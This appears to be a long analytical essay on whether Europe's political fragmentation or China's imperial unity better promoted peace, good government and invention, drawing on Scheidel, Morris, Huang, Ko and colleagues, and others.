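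Dincecco and Onorato argue that peasants moved into cities for protection. Armies burned crops, took food and conscripted men, while a city had walls and many defenders. They also tested whether armies had instead gone where rich cities were already growing. A conflict in the following century did not clearly predict a city's present size, and larger cities were not more likely to see fighting later. The estimated effect of conflict on city size falls to about 4 percent, no longer reliably distinguishable from zero, when they allow each city its own long-term trend. They also can't rule out that some peasants came because war had ruined their farms, or because higher wages after the Black Death created more work in towns.

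Refugees who fill a city are people the surrounding villages have lost. Some of them may eventually have become more productive, because towns make it easier to trade and to learn from others. But early modern cities were very unhealthy, and more people died in them than were born. City walls protected the refugees, but if the countryside had been safe, peasants could have moved to town when they saw a reason to.

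This is also a problem for using city size to measure good government, since a city may be large because the villages around it are dangerous. Schönholzer and Weese partly avoid the problem by comparing cities in the same period and controlling for takeovers, but if a state often fought near its own cities, refugees could have raised its score. Their finding that captured cities shrank does not contradict Dincecco and Onorato's, because most cities with a war nearby were not captured.

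Schönholzer argues in his essay that these two mechanisms can't be the whole story because they imply that more war is always better. This is a little too strong, since a war can kill so many people or destroy so many towns that nobody benefits. But he is right that neither mechanism explains why the gains would outlast the fighting, though better government might.

### Did modern growth need the fall of Rome?

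The historian Walter Scheidel makes a much larger claim for Europe's divisions in *Escape from Rome* (2019). He argues that the most important precondition for modern economic growth was that nothing like the Roman Empire ever returned to Europe. Rome ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's population, and no later power ruled more than about 20 percent. Large empires also fell in East Asia, the Middle East and India, but others usually took their place.

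Scheidel first tries to show that Europe's fragmentation was no accident. He considers seven occasions when an empire might have returned, from the eastern Roman attempt to reconquer the west in the sixth century to the wars of Louis XIV and Napoleon. He concludes that no small, plausible change to events could have produced a lasting empire on any of them. In the early Middle Ages, the Roman tax system had disappeared in the west, landowners controlled most of the soldiers, and the Church had its own authority, so a conqueror would have had to rebuild the state as well as win the battles. By the sixteenth century, the other powers formed alliances against anyone who came close to building an empire.

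He then argues that these divisions made growth possible. Weak kings had to bargain with nobles and towns, which left room for parliaments and self-governing cities. People could also flee a hostile ruler, as Gibbon had pointed out. Rival states paid for voyages overseas, which an empire would have had less reason to do. Historians disagree about whether institutions, science, colonies or war did most to make Europe rich, but Scheidel claims it doesn't matter who is right, because all of these depended on the absence of an empire. The argument is so broad that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

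In a 2019 Stanford News interview, *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says*, Scheidel accepted that fragmentation caused great suffering and that empires provided peace and stability. He thinks that empires also tended to stifle experiment and dissent to preserve the existing order.

Koyama, who has written about China's unity and Europe's divisions, finds the argument fairly persuasive, but says that we don't know "how much it mattered". We have no second Europe, ruled by an empire, to compare with the real one. Historians can imagine one, but their conclusions depend on their assumptions about how premodern states and economies worked. Koyama also notes that the book treats India and the Middle East much more briefly than Europe and China.

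Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, likewise accepts that competition among states was decisive for Europe's early modern development, though he has worked with Scheidel and so is not entirely independent. He believes selection worked both by eliminating badly organized states, as happened to Poland, and by imitation, which may have been more common. But he does not accept that the division of power within European states, among kings, nobles, cities and the Church, was also important, a view that fits poorly with Schönholzer and Weese's evidence about parliaments.

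Turchin's main advice is to stop treating Europe as unique, because it differed from everywhere else in many ways and a single case can't show which of them mattered. He wants explicit mathematical models and data from many more societies. He lists other inventive groups of rival states, including classical Greece, China before its first unification, and the cities of medieval northern Italy. These cases support the idea that rivalry encourages discovery, but none led directly to sustained growth. Like Europe, southern India and Southeast Asia had no recurring large empires, but they did not industrialize first. So fragmentation was not enough by itself, and Scheidel can claim only that it was necessary.

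The economic historians Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong are much more skeptical. In *Before and Beyond Divergence* (2011), which Schönholzer and Weese quote, they see Europe's political competition "less as the source of economic virtue and more as a vice". War destroyed capital, raised taxes and interrupted trade, while peace over a large area let people specialize and trade over long distances. Rosenthal and Wong do think that war helped Europe in one way, which no ruler intended and which had little to do with better government. War pushed workshops out of the countryside and into walled towns, where expensive food and labor gave employers more reason to replace workers with machines.

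They also doubt that differences in political institutions explain as much as many economists think. Germany grew quickly before 1914 although it was not fully democratic, and Ireland shared little of England's economic success during their 120 years of union. The Irish case is a problem for any method that assigns one quality to a whole state, because the same government can serve one part of its territory much better than another.

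Schönholzer and Weese think their results are consistent with both views, because competition replaced some bad governments but also did a great deal of damage. They conclude that in some periods Europe's economy might have done better with slower reform and less war. Their evidence can't show that rivalry usually favors good government, because it comes from a single continent, where rivalry seems to have done so on average. They mention ancient Greece as a possible counterexample, because cities there with seemingly good institutions lost to more powerful states that were worse for growth.

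## Was the Roman Empire peaceful, and what did its peace cost?

Scheidel argues that Europe grew rich because nothing replaced the Roman Empire, but the people who lived through its fall lost some of the peace it had provided. At its height the empire ruled about 60 million people, and many of its provinces went for generations without seeing a hostile army. Historians date the Pax Romana, or Roman peace, from 27 BC, when Augustus became the first emperor, to the death of Marcus Aurelius in AD 180. The Romans fought many wars during those two centuries, mostly on or beyond the frontiers.

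### Who called it peace

Augustus himself promoted the idea of a Roman peace. In 13 BC the Senate voted to build him an altar to Peace on Rome's Field of Mars, which was named after the god of war. In the official record of his achievements, Augustus boasted that the Senate had ordered the doors of the shrine of Janus closed three times during his rule. By his account, the Romans closed them only when victories had brought peace everywhere, and had done so just twice before he was born.

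The Greek orator Aelius Aristides praised the Roman peace in a speech at Rome in the middle of the second century. He said that wars had become so remote that people took reports of them for myths, and that cities which used to fight one another now competed to have the finest gymnasiums and fountains. Aristides owned estates in Asia Minor, one of the safest and richest parts of the empire, and he had good reason to flatter the emperor.

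The best-known attack on the Roman peace also comes from a Roman, the senator Tacitus. He wrote a biography of his father-in-law Agricola, who defeated the Caledonians in Scotland in AD 83. In it, the Caledonian chief Calgacus tells his men before the battle that the Romans make a desert and call it peace. Tacitus almost certainly invented the speech, so it is evidence of how a Roman senator imagined conquest looked to its victims. He put the dead at 10,000 Caledonians and 360 Romans.

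### The violence that remained

Rome had been at war for centuries before it could offer peace. Koyama reports that the Roman Republic fought in 291 of the 310 years between 410 and 101 BC. In 225 BC it had about 160,000 men under arms out of 3 million people, or 5.3 percent. Of the European states he compares it with, only eighteenth-century Prussia and Sweden approached or exceeded that share, and Sweden's army soon collapsed. Koyama likens the Republic to a criminal gang that compensated its victims by taking them along on the next crime, because defeated Italians became allies who supplied soldiers for further wars.

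The Greek biographer Plutarch wrote that Julius Caesar's armies killed a million people in Gaul in the 50s BC and captured another million. Nobody can check these numbers, and Roman generals benefited from exaggerating. But even a fraction of those losses would have been enormous for a region that probably had five to ten million people.

Conquest slowed after Augustus. By about AD 100 the army had 360,000 men, only 0.6 percent of the population, and most of them were stationed on the frontiers. That share had fallen by almost nine-tenths, which is the best evidence that interstate war became rarer for the people Rome ruled. Greek cities no longer fought each other, and neither did the tribes of Gaul.

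War continued at the empire's edges. Rome lost three legions in Germany in AD 9, invaded Britain in 43 and finished conquering Dacia, in modern Romania, in 106. Marcus Aurelius's armies fought the Parthian empire for five years and then spent much of the rest of his reign fighting Germanic and other peoples on the Danube. In 2025 archaeologists in Vienna announced that they had found a pit with the hastily buried remains of about 150 men, probably soldiers who died in a battle near the Danube frontier around the end of the first century. A 2014 book review in *Prospect* describes a general pattern in which empires keep peace inside by pushing war out to their borders.

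Rebellions killed many people inside the frontiers. Jews rose against Rome in 66, 115 and 132. Josephus, a Jewish commander who went over to the Romans, wrote that 1.1 million people died in the siege of Jerusalem in AD 70, more than the city could plausibly have held. The Roman historian Cassius Dio wrote that 580,000 Jewish men were killed in battle during the last revolt, and that hunger, disease and fire killed countless others. Modern historians distrust both totals, but excavations have confirmed that the last revolt left many villages in Judaea destroyed or abandoned.

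Roman armies also fought one another, because the empire never settled on a rule for choosing its next ruler. After Nero killed himself in 68, four men held the throne within about a year, and soldiers sacked the Italian city of Cremona. The next comparable civil war began in 193, when the murder of an emperor led to four years of fighting among rivals. Between 235 and 284 Rome had more than twenty emperors, most of whom died violently. Gaul and Syria broke away for a time, and invaders crossed the Rhine and the Danube.

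Novak, Yavuz and colleagues (2025) recount the history of Mursa, now Osijek in Croatia, in *Multidisciplinary study of human remains from the 3rd century mass grave*. The Romans secured the area by crushing a revolt in AD 9. A camp and then a town grew up near the Danube frontier, and Hadrian made it a colony in 133. Wars in Marcus Aurelius's time badly damaged the city. It recovered, but Roman armies fought each other outside its walls in 260 and again in 351.

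The study describes seven men whose bodies were thrown into a disused well. Radiocarbon dates and a coin from 251 fit the battle of 260, though the radiocarbon dates also fit a later one. The men's mixed ancestry suggests they were soldiers from different parts of the empire. Only two skeletons have weapon wounds from around the time of death. If all seven died in or after the battle, as Novak and colleagues think likely, counts based on bones may miss most violent deaths.

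### Did fewer people die violently?

Rome clearly reduced fighting between independent polities by absorbing most of them. It's much harder to say whether a smaller share of people died by violence, counting civil wars, massacres, executions, murders and deaths in the arena. A post on the blog Cold Takes, *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*, warns that long-run figures of this kind are very uncertain.

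The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris thinks that the rate of violent death fell a great deal, and that war was the cause. *The Evolution of War* (Morris 2012) argues that the process began with farming, which made land more crowded. Hunter-gatherers who lost a fight could usually move away, but farmers had fields and nowhere else to go, so the winners absorbed them into larger societies, which became states. Their rulers then suppressed violence among their subjects, because peaceful subjects paid more tax and made the society stronger against its enemies.

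In *War, What Is It Good For?* (2014), Morris accepts that Rome killed millions of Gauls and Greeks, but argues that conquest, or the fear of it, was almost the only way people ever found to build large, safe societies, and that the losers' descendants eventually became better off too. In its review of the book, The Daily Beast quotes Calgacus in reply.

Morris puts violent deaths at 10 to 20 percent of all deaths in Stone Age societies and 1 to 2 percent in the twentieth century. His figure for the Roman, Chinese and Indian empires of about two thousand years ago is 2 to 5 percent. He calls this a guess and says that no reliable statistics survive. He assumed that the empires' rate was between the Stone Age and modern ranges, and placed it near the modern end after reading ancient literature and looking at art and scattered excavations. He guessed 5 to 10 percent for the years 200 to 1400,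 when many large empires broke up.

Even this favorable guess implies a lot of killing. If 60 million people lived in the empire and life expectancy was 25 years, about 2.4 million died each year. If 2 to 5 percent of those deaths were violent, that is 48,000 to 120,000 people a year, or 80 to 200 for every 100,000 inhabitants. In 2025 the world death rate from organized violence was about 3 per 100,000, and adding ordinary homicide would bring it to somewhat under 10.

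Whether conquest saved lives depends on how violent these regions were before the Romans came. If the wars of conquest killed 3 million people and Roman rule then cut violent deaths from 5 to 3 percent of all deaths, it would have saved 48,000 lives a year and offset the deaths from conquest in about 63 years. If the share fell only from 4 to 3.5 percent, that would have taken 250 years, longer than the Pax Romana lasted. The Romans mostly conquered kingdoms, cities and farming peoples with chiefs and armies of their own, so Roman rule should be compared with those societies, not with the Stone Age.

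### What the skeletons show

Bones are the only direct evidence that covers ordinary people. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* reports skull injuries in an average of about 11 percent of Stone Age farmers across six regions, including fatal injuries in about 3 percent. *The Late Iron Age in Switzerland*, a review of burials from the last centuries before Rome took over, lists skull injuries in 9 of 231 people (4 percent) from regular cemeteries. Eight of the nine injuries had healed, and some may have been accidents. The sample is small and from one country, and graves miss people who died far from home, but the evidence doesn't suggest that Rome had a very violent society to pacify there.

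Baten and Steckel (2019), in *The History of Violence in Europe*, compared skeletons from more than 70 sites over two thousand years. They counted adults with a weapon wound or a skull injury, who made up about 5.5 percent of the whole sample. After they adjusted for region, age and sex, the early medieval rate was far above that of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The Roman-era rate was only slightly above the modern rate, and the difference could be chance. The pattern was the same for injuries above the hat brim line, which blows cause more often than falls do.

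Violence seems to have risen after the western empire fell, which would support Morris, but Baten and Steckel emphasize that they found no dramatic decline in violence between the first century and the fifteenth. Only 8 percent of their skeletons, fewer than 400, belong to the Roman-era group. The study dates that group inconsistently, from the year 0 to the fourth century in one part and from the third century to the fifth in another. Most Romans cremated their dead until the second century, so the sample may include few people who lived during the Pax Romana. The study also has few skeletons from the Mediterranean, the center of the empire, and those showed much more violence than the ones from northwestern Europe.

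Violence can rise over a period in which states become much larger. Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023), in *Violence trends in the ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, found that violence declined between about 3300 and 1500 BC, when cities and early states were developing, but increased again between 1500 and 400 BC. By Morris's own figures, the largest empires grew about tenfold between the second millennium BC and the first. The finding doesn't refute Morris, because the later period also included the collapse of several Bronze Age kingdoms around 1200 BC, which he would expect to increase violence.

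### The argument about productive war

Morris calls wars that build large societies productive and wars that break them up counterproductive. In Reason's *Blood and Leviathan*, the historian Stephen Davies objects that the distinction seems to depend only on the result. If a war counts as productive because it produced a stable state, then saying that productive wars create stable states explains nothing. Morris attributes the difference to cavalry from the steppe, which kept breaking up the settled empires after about AD 200. Davies replies that nomads rarely reached western Europe after 955, yet no empire united it. The historian Jeremy Black (2014), in *War! What is it Good For?*, calls Morris's account "overly monocausal and systematic".

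The economist John Quiggin (2019), in *No true war is bad?*, finds Morris's argument fairly convincing for the Roman world around AD 100 and unconvincing for everything since. Two or three dozen states now occupy the empire's former territory, after nineteen centuries of war which by that argument should have produced larger ones. The European Union has joined many of them together, but its founders were trying to avoid war. Morris could answer that the Union grew up under American military protection, but he would still be conceding that states can combine without one conquering the rest.

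Davies and Quiggin are right that Morris has no general law. His narrower claim about Rome, that a government strong enough to tax a province usually stopped private armies from fighting in it, seems sound to me-

### Did peace make the empire rich?

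## Were China's unified dynasties more peaceful and less inventive?

Chinese rulers reunified their empire several times after it broke up, whereas nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire in western Europe. Historians can therefore compare unified and divided centuries in the same region, but only roughly, because population, technology and record keeping also changed between periods.

### Battles in unified and divided centuries

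In *States and Wars*, Chen and Ma (2023) sorted 2,471 battles between 221 BC and 1911 by who fought them. The battles came from a chronology that Chinese military historians compiled, mostly from official dynastic histories. Chen and Ma called a regime nomadic if its capital lay north of the Great Wall and agrarian if it lay south. Nomadic and agrarian regimes fought each other in 990 battles, or 40 percent (the paper's text gives about 60 percent, which doesn't match its totals). Agrarian regimes fought one another in 789, and governments fought rebels in 692.

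Chen and Ma call the wars between agrarian regimes civil wars, but most were interstate wars because they were fought between independent polities. The labels can be arbitrary. Under their scheme, the Taiping, who rose against the Qing dynasty in 1850, were rebels until they set up a capital at Nanjing in 1853, after which the same conflict became a war between two regimes.

The paper also gives battle totals by dynasty, which add up to about 2,800, somewhat more than the number of battles sorted by type. Grouping these totals into unified and divided periods gives these rates.

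| Period | Government | Battles per year |
|---|---|---|
| 221 BC–AD 220 | Mostly unified (Qin, Han) | 0.9 |
| 220–589 | Mostly divided | 1.3 |
| 581–907 | Mostly unified (Sui, Tang) | 0.8 |
| 907–1279 | Divided (Song and its rivals) | 1.4 |
| 1280–1911 | Unified (Yuan, Ming, Qing) | 1.8 |

Until 1279, the unified periods had about a third fewer battles per year than the divided ones, but the pattern breaks down after that. The unified Ming dynasty (1368–1644) had 2.05 battles a year, more than the 1.56 of the Three Kingdoms, a divided period famous for its wars. Records from later centuries survive better, so some of the increase may not be real. Each battle also counts as one, however many people died in it.

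Unity did change who fought. From the tenth century on, battles between agrarian states became rarer and rebellions more common. Unified periods averaged about one rebel battle every three years, but rebellions came in bursts, with 6.2 battles a year in the 620s and about five a year in the 1260s, 1550s and 1850s.

Hoffman's comparison with Europe shows the same limits of unity. Between 1500 and 1799, China was at war with foreigners 56 percent of the time, slightly more than France at 52 percent, and this count leaves out rebellions. Without wars against nomads, China's share falls to 3 percent, and a good part of that must be the war against Japan in Korea in the 1590s. China had almost no wars with settled neighbors because it had absorbed most of those that could have fought it.

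### Deaths when dynasties fell

China's worst wars were also deadlier than Europe's. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 with estimated death tolls above five million, compared with two in Europe, though they call all such figures highly speculative. As in the Thirty Years' War, most victims died of hunger and disease.

In 755 An Lushan, a general of nomadic descent, rebelled against the Tang dynasty and started an eight-year war. Tax registers listed about 53 million people just before the revolt and about 17 million in 764. Some lists of history's worst wars have counted the 36 million difference as deaths. Most historians think many of the missing people had fled or lived where officials could no longer count them. The writer Matthew White, whose compendium Ko and colleagues used, settled on 13 million deaths, but that is also a guess. The registers had also missed many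 people after the Han dynasty collapsed. The recorded population fell from more than 50 million to 7 million, but the historian Cao Shuji estimates that the true figure in the late third century was 23 million.

The usual estimate for the fall of the Ming and the Manchu conquest that followed is about 25 million deaths. Drought, famine and epidemics were killing people before the Manchus arrived, and Chinese rebels had already captured Beijing, so it is hard to say how many deaths the fighting caused. A survivor's diary put the dead in the Manchu sack of Yangzhou in 1645 at 800,000, probably more people than the city held.

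The Taiping war (1850–1864) began under Hong Xiuquan, who had failed the civil service examinations four times. Ma, in *Debin Ma considers the modern and ancient historical roots*, puts the deaths at 20 to 30 million, or 5 to 7 percent of a population of around 430 million. Cao estimates more than 70 million. The Qing court could not defeat the rebels with its own troops. It survived because Zeng Guofan, a Chinese official, raised an army in his home province that was loyal to him personally. A Roman general in his position would probably have made himself emperor, but Zeng disbanded most of his army within months of taking Nanjing.

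Rare disasters of this size can outweigh long stretches of peace. Suppose that 25 million people died when the Ming fell and that the dynasty had ruled an average of 120 million people for 276 years. That comes to about 75 deaths a year for every 100,000 people, some 25 times the world's rate of death from organized violence in 2025. To match that rate, a Europe of 80 million people would have had to lose about 17 million to war over the same 276 years. The Thirty Years' War killed 5 to 8 million, and other European wars in the period killed several million more. On these numbers, China under one government may have lost a larger share of its people than divided Europe did, although the Ming's quieter years alone would suggest the opposite. The estimates are too weak to settle the question.

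### Why one strong enemy favored one empire

Ko and colleagues argue that the nomads who attacked China also gave it a reason to reunite. They model a region as a line of length 1, with people spread evenly along it. Each state collects taxes, chooses a capital and builds an army of strength M. The army costs θM², so doubling it quadruples the bill. At a distance t from the capital its strength is only

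M − βt²

because armies are hard to supply far from home. The eleventh-century Chinese scholar Shen Kuo calculated that a soldier on an 18-day march needed one porter to carry his food, and that a 31-day march took three.

Let θ be 0.1 and β be 60, and let the whole region yield 100 in taxes. Suppose an enemy of strength 25 threatens one end of the line. An empire can put its capital at that end and build an army of 25, which costs 62.5. If two states share the region, the one next to the enemy needs the same army but has only 50 to pay for it, and it also has a rival behind it, so it can't survive for long.

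Now suppose a weaker enemy, of strength 18, threatens each end. An empire with its capital in the middle loses 60 × 0.5² = 15 of its strength on the way to either frontier, so it needs an army of 33. That costs 108.9, more than it collects. Two states with capitals at opposite ends each need an army of only 18, which costs 32.4 of the 50 each state has.

China resembled the model's region with one strong enemy. Every major invasion before 1800 came from the north, and mountains, rainforest and ocean protected the other sides. Early medieval Western Europe, by contrast, faced Vikings from the north, Magyars from the east and Arabs from the south. Chinese rulers also chose their capitals as the model predicts. Chang'an and Beijing, both near the northern frontier and far from the economic center, served as the capital for more than 80 percent of the years of unified rule.

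To test the idea, Ko and colleagues compared the number of nomadic attacks in each decade between 220 BC and 1839 with whether China had a single ruler. An extra attack lowered the chance of unity by 1.2 percentage points in the same decade, presumably because it weakened whoever was in power, but raised it by about 2 points in the next. Unity also tends to last once it exists, so the long-run effect is larger:

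(−0.0120 + 0.0196) / (1 − 0.906 + 0.283 − 0.256) = 0.063

The top line adds the two effects of an attack, and the bottom line allows for the way unity in one decade carries over into the next three. The result is a 6.3-point rise in the probability of unity for each additional attack per decade. A method that also lets unity affect attacks gives 8.3 points. China suffered 2.5 attacks in an average decade, so the effect is substantial. Using droughts and floods to predict attacks gives 20.4 points, but Ko and colleagues distrust that figure because bad weather could break up an empire or help a new one form even without nomad attacks.

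Chen and Ma also found that wars with nomads left fewer and larger agrarian states, and that the adjustment took roughly 90 years. A later version of the paper, *States and Wars* (2024), adds that wars between agrarian states made division more lasting. This is only partial confirmation, because both teams used the same chronology of battles and any errors in it would affect both.

Ko and colleagues' model doesn't explain why the number of European states kept rising after about 1100, even though outside threats to western Europe weakened. They attribute the rise to independent cities and the Catholic Church. The model also doesn't explain why China's periods of division became so short after 1300. They attribute this to the examination system, which undermined the great aristocratic families.

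War among the Chinese states produced the first unification. About thirty states were competing in the eighth century BC. Qin, the eventual winner, registered land and households so that it could tax and conscript people directly, and replaced hereditary lords with appointed officials and soldiers promoted on merit. This resembles Tilly's account of how war built states in Europe. But in China conquest continued until 221 BC, when Qin was the only state left and no longer had the rivals that had made it improve its government.

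### Lower taxes and deeper collapses

In Ko and colleagues' model, rival states must arm against each other even when no outsider threatens them, while an empire without enemies needs no army. An empire that faces an enemy protects only as many people as it must to prevent a revolution, and cutting taxes for the rest may be cheaper than defending them.

Chinese taxes were low. In 1750 the Qing collected the equivalent of 11.8 grams of silver per person, while the average European state collected 58. Those amounts were 6 percent and 27 percent of a bare subsistence income. By 1780 the Chinese figure had fallen to 9.2 grams and the English figure had risen to 172.3.

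People who pay less tax can afford more children. Dividing total tax revenue by revenue per person in Ko and colleagues' figures gives a Chinese population of about 174 million in 1700 and 301 million in 1780, a rise of 73 percent. The same calculation gives a rise of 55 percent for England and 25 percent for France. Some of China's growth was recovery from seventeenth-century wars, and American crops such as maize and sweet potatoes helped, but the Qing peace clearly contributed too.

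In the model, invaders do damage further inland before a frugal empire's army stops them. Rival states protect more territory because they have armed against each other. One historian whom Ko and colleagues cite estimates that China's population fell by 30 million, or almost a third, between 1223 and 1292, the period of the Mongol conquest. The fall of the Mongols' Yuan dynasty may have reduced it by up to another quarter. After Rome fell, Europe as a whole had only one comparable population collapse, the Black Death, which war did not cause.

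China may also have lost knowledge in these collapses. Before cheap books and machines, much technical skill existed only in the people who practiced it, and a craft that took centuries to develop could disappear if the few masters in a region died. Ko and colleagues suggest that these repeated losses help explain why the world's most populous economy did not industrialize first. If they are right, China fell behind mainly because its progress kept getting interrupted, and a peaceful empire that never collapsed might have done very well.

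### Counting Chinese inventions

Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, thinks unity itself made China less inventive. He and his colleagues spent six years building a database of 10,350 Chinese inventions from the fifth century BC to the nineteenth century AD. According to *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), a summary by Jesus College, Cambridge, of a lecture Huang gave there, the database draws on *Science and Civilisation in China*, the history begun by Joseph Needham, and a history of science by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. For each period, Huang divides the number of inventions by the population in millions. The result is highest for the divided centuries between the Han and Sui dynasties, from 220 to about 580. He calls this China's "European moment", a time of warfare, frequent changes of government, competing ideas and talented people who could move between courts.

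The score fell after the Sui reunified China in 589. A later lecture, summarized in SCCEI's *Lessons of History* (2023), divides the whole record into a peak from the fourth century BC to the sixth century AD, a decline until the thirteenth century and a second decline after that. Huang attributes the declines to political unity and ideological conformity. But the peak includes more than four centuries of unified rule under the Qin and Han, so a unified empire could evidently be inventive for a long time.

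A score based on inventions per person depends heavily on population estimates. If people made 100 inventions in the late third century, a population of 23 million gives 4.3 inventions per million, but the official figure of 7 million gives 14.3. Huang uses historians' estimates rather than raw registers, which should avoid errors that large. But the estimates are most uncertain in the centuries when his score peaks, and his audience in Cambridge raised this problem.

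Inventions per person may also be the wrong measure. One person's discovery can benefit everyone, so a society can draw on the total number of inventions. A population of 23 million that makes three inventions per million people has 69, while a population of 100 million that makes one per million has 100 and is better off technically. A small population in a time of plague and war could therefore look unusually creative by this measure without producing more ideas than a large one at peace.

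Huang's main score gives every invention the same weight, so gunpowder counts as much as a minor improvement to a tool. In *Autocracy and Stagnation*, a ChinaTalk interview, he says the peak doesn't move when he gives more weight to major inventions, partly because of advances in pure mathematics. That test still depends on someone's judgment of which inventions were major. Ma, who shares much of Huang's view of modern China, describes the database as a mixture of disparate inventions with varying definitions, and thinks its sweeping conclusion would leave some historians "gasping for air".

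A count based on surviving texts has other problems. Many early books are lost, so the early figures could be too low. Printing made later books more likely to survive, which should favor later dynasties and makes the decline Huang finds more striking. On the other hand, Needham was especially interested in showing that China had invented things before Europe, and basic techniques such as papermaking necessarily first appear early.

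### Exams or unity?

Even if inventiveness fell after 589, political unity may not be the reason. The Sui began to choose officials by a national written examination, the keju, in the 580s, just as they were reuniting the country. Lawfare's *A Civilization of Exams*, a review of Huang's book, attributes the decline to the years boys and men spent on the Confucian classics, which left them little time or inclination for anything else. Because the exam and reunification came together, comparing dates can't separate their effects.

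Huang thinks the exams helped hold unified China together. In the first two rounds, examiners did not know whose papers they were marking, and he and the economist Clair Yang found that family background had no effect on scores. In the final round, where the emperor presided and knew the candidates, men from wealthy families did worse. Huang and Yang think emperors wanted to keep anyone with an independent power base out of high office. Coups became less frequent after the Sui introduced the exams, which gave ambitious men a reason to support the dynasty. On this account, the exams reduced coups but also narrowed what clever people worked on.

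Ma objects to parts of this story, especially Huang's claim that the exams decayed under the Qing. He says Qing rulers had perfected them as a means of control, and that large-scale selling of degrees was a temporary response to the Taiping war. Chen and Ma offer a different reason why unity might discourage reform. Reformers in a European state could point to a neighbor's example, while Chinese reformers had few foreign models they thought worth copying and so compared their dynasty with earlier ones.

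### The Song beside its rivals

The Song dynasty (960–1279) is the hardest case for Huang's view, as he admits in the ChinaTalk interview. Dong and Cheng (2024), in *Neo-Confucianism and the rise of science and technology in Medieval China*, describe a surge in mechanical engineering, metallurgy, shipbuilding and medicine. Bi Sheng invented movable type about 400 years before Gutenberg. Chinese sailors used the compass on a large scale, as soldiers did gunpowder, and by the thirteenth century workers were making hemp thread with water-powered machinery of a kind that Europeans used in the 1700s. Needham found that every branch of Chinese science he followed, applied or pure, had its focal point in the Song. Another quantitative study, which Dong and Cheng cite, found faster progress under the Northern Song than under other dynasties.

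The Song also expanded the exams and made them more anonymous, which counts against the idea that exams alone stifled invention. Whether the dynasty is evidence against political unity depends on whether it was unified. Huang calls it a unified empire, and Dong and Cheng use it as a counterexample to Mokyr's argument that fragmentation protected new ideas. But Chen and Ma place it in a phase of division, because the Song never ruled all of China. The Khitan Liao held the area around modern Beijing, the Tanguts ruled a state in the northwest, and in 1127 the Jurchen Jin conquered the whole north. The Northern Song fought about 79 percent of its battles against nomadic regimes.

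Song China was partly a unified empire and partly one state among rivals. Most Chinese people lived under one government, which gave merchants a huge internal market, but that government had neighbors strong enough to destroy it. In 1005 the Song made peace with the Liao by agreeing to send them 200,000 bolts of silk and 100,000 ounces of silver a year, and the peace lasted more than a century. The Song still kept an army of over a million men in the 1040s and paid for much of it by taxing trade, so the government had a financial interest in commerce that the Ming and Qing mostly lacked. Soldiers used the fire lance, an early gunpowder weapon, to defend the city of De'an in 1132. Movable type was also invented under the Song, but its link to rivalry between states is much less obvious.

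Dong and Cheng propose a cause that has little to do with rivals. They counted words for broad learning, skepticism and the search for underlying principles in the works of Song Confucian scholars. Prefectures where these ideas were more popular also produced more scientific and technical writing, and local academies helped to spread the ideas. To check which way the influence ran, Dong and Cheng used the frequency of war in each place between 859 and 959 to predict where the new philosophy took hold. This method works only if those wars affected later science through philosophy alone, but they could also have moved craftsmen and scholars between regions. Comparing Song prefectures also can't test the effect of foreign rivals, since every prefecture had the same ones.

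The Song is therefore weak evidence that invention needs many equal states, but somewhat better evidence that a large country can be inventive while it has serious rivals. One of those rivals, the Mongols, finished conquering it in 1279.

### Guns in the Qing peace

Weapons give the clearest evidence that peace slowed Chinese invention. In *Ways of War*, the historian Tonio Andrade argues that China matched or surpassed the West in war well into the eighteenth century. In the sixteenth century, the Ming general Qi Jiguang drilled his musketeers in advanced techniques some forty years before those techniques seem to have appeared in Europe. Under the Qing, China then had nearly a century of relative peace, perhaps the least warlike period in its long history. Its armies and weapons decayed while European states kept fighting and improving theirs, and Britain easily won the Opium War of 1839–1842.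 Andrade concludes that China's weakness was a short-term result of Qing dominance, and that a country that is too successful in war may in the long run become vulnerable to enemies from more warlike regions. His argument fits the tournament model, in which weapons improve when closely matched rulers spend heavily on war.

In *The Age of Gunpowder*, a review of Andrade's book, Vries (2017) doubts that China was ever so close to Europe militarily. The seventeenth-century battles that Andrade uses were skirmishes with at most a couple of hundred Europeans, whom the Chinese and Koreans usually outnumbered, and Korean musketeers played the central role in two of them. From then on, military ideas traveled only from the West to China. The Qing destroyed the Zunghars, their last great nomadic enemy, in the 1750s, but the Zunghars numbered about 600,000 people and had fairly simple weapons.

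Vries also points out that the peace was incomplete. The Qing invaded Burma between 1765 and 1769 with disastrous results, did badly in Vietnam in 1788–1789, and fought an unimpressive campaign in Nepal soon afterwards. In 1809 and 1810 they had to ask the British and Portuguese for help against pirates. None of these embarrassments led to military reform, as they should have if war by itself drove improvement. Andrade answers that none of these wars threatened the dynasty enough to force a change. That seems plausible, but it implies that what mattered was danger to the regime, and the number of wars is only a rough guide to that danger.

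Money was another obstacle. In 1780 the Qing took in about 2,770 tons of silver, compared with England's 1,630, but governed around thirty times as many people. Their spending on the army kept falling in the first half of the nineteenth century. Vries blames the low revenue, along with arrogance and neglect, and notes that even defeat in the Opium War did not at first persuade the court to change. The low taxes that Ko and colleagues count among the benefits of unity left the Qing unable to pay for a modern army or navy when they needed one.

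## Can states compete without going to war?

A region has to choose between one ruler and frequent war only if rival states can't compete in other ways. Guns before 1800 are the clearest case of progress that needed fighting, and China's weapons fell behind during the Qing peace. But parliaments, science and much of public administration spread largely through imitation and migration. States that let people and ideas move freely and settled their disputes peacefully could have most of the gains from rivalry with much less destruction. Whether they can do so depends on why wars happen.

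### Why rivals fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments don't simply agree on the outcome they expect from a war and save the cost of fighting it. Suppose that states 1 and 2 both want a territory, and that x is the share state 1 gets in a settlement. If they fight, state 1 wins the whole territory with probability p, and the war costs the two states the equivalent of c₁ and c₂. Fighting is then worth p − c₁ to state 1 and 1 − p − c₂ to state 2. Both prefer the settlement if

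p − c₁ < x < p + c₂

Because war always costs something, there is always such a range of settlements, which Fearon calls the bargaining range.

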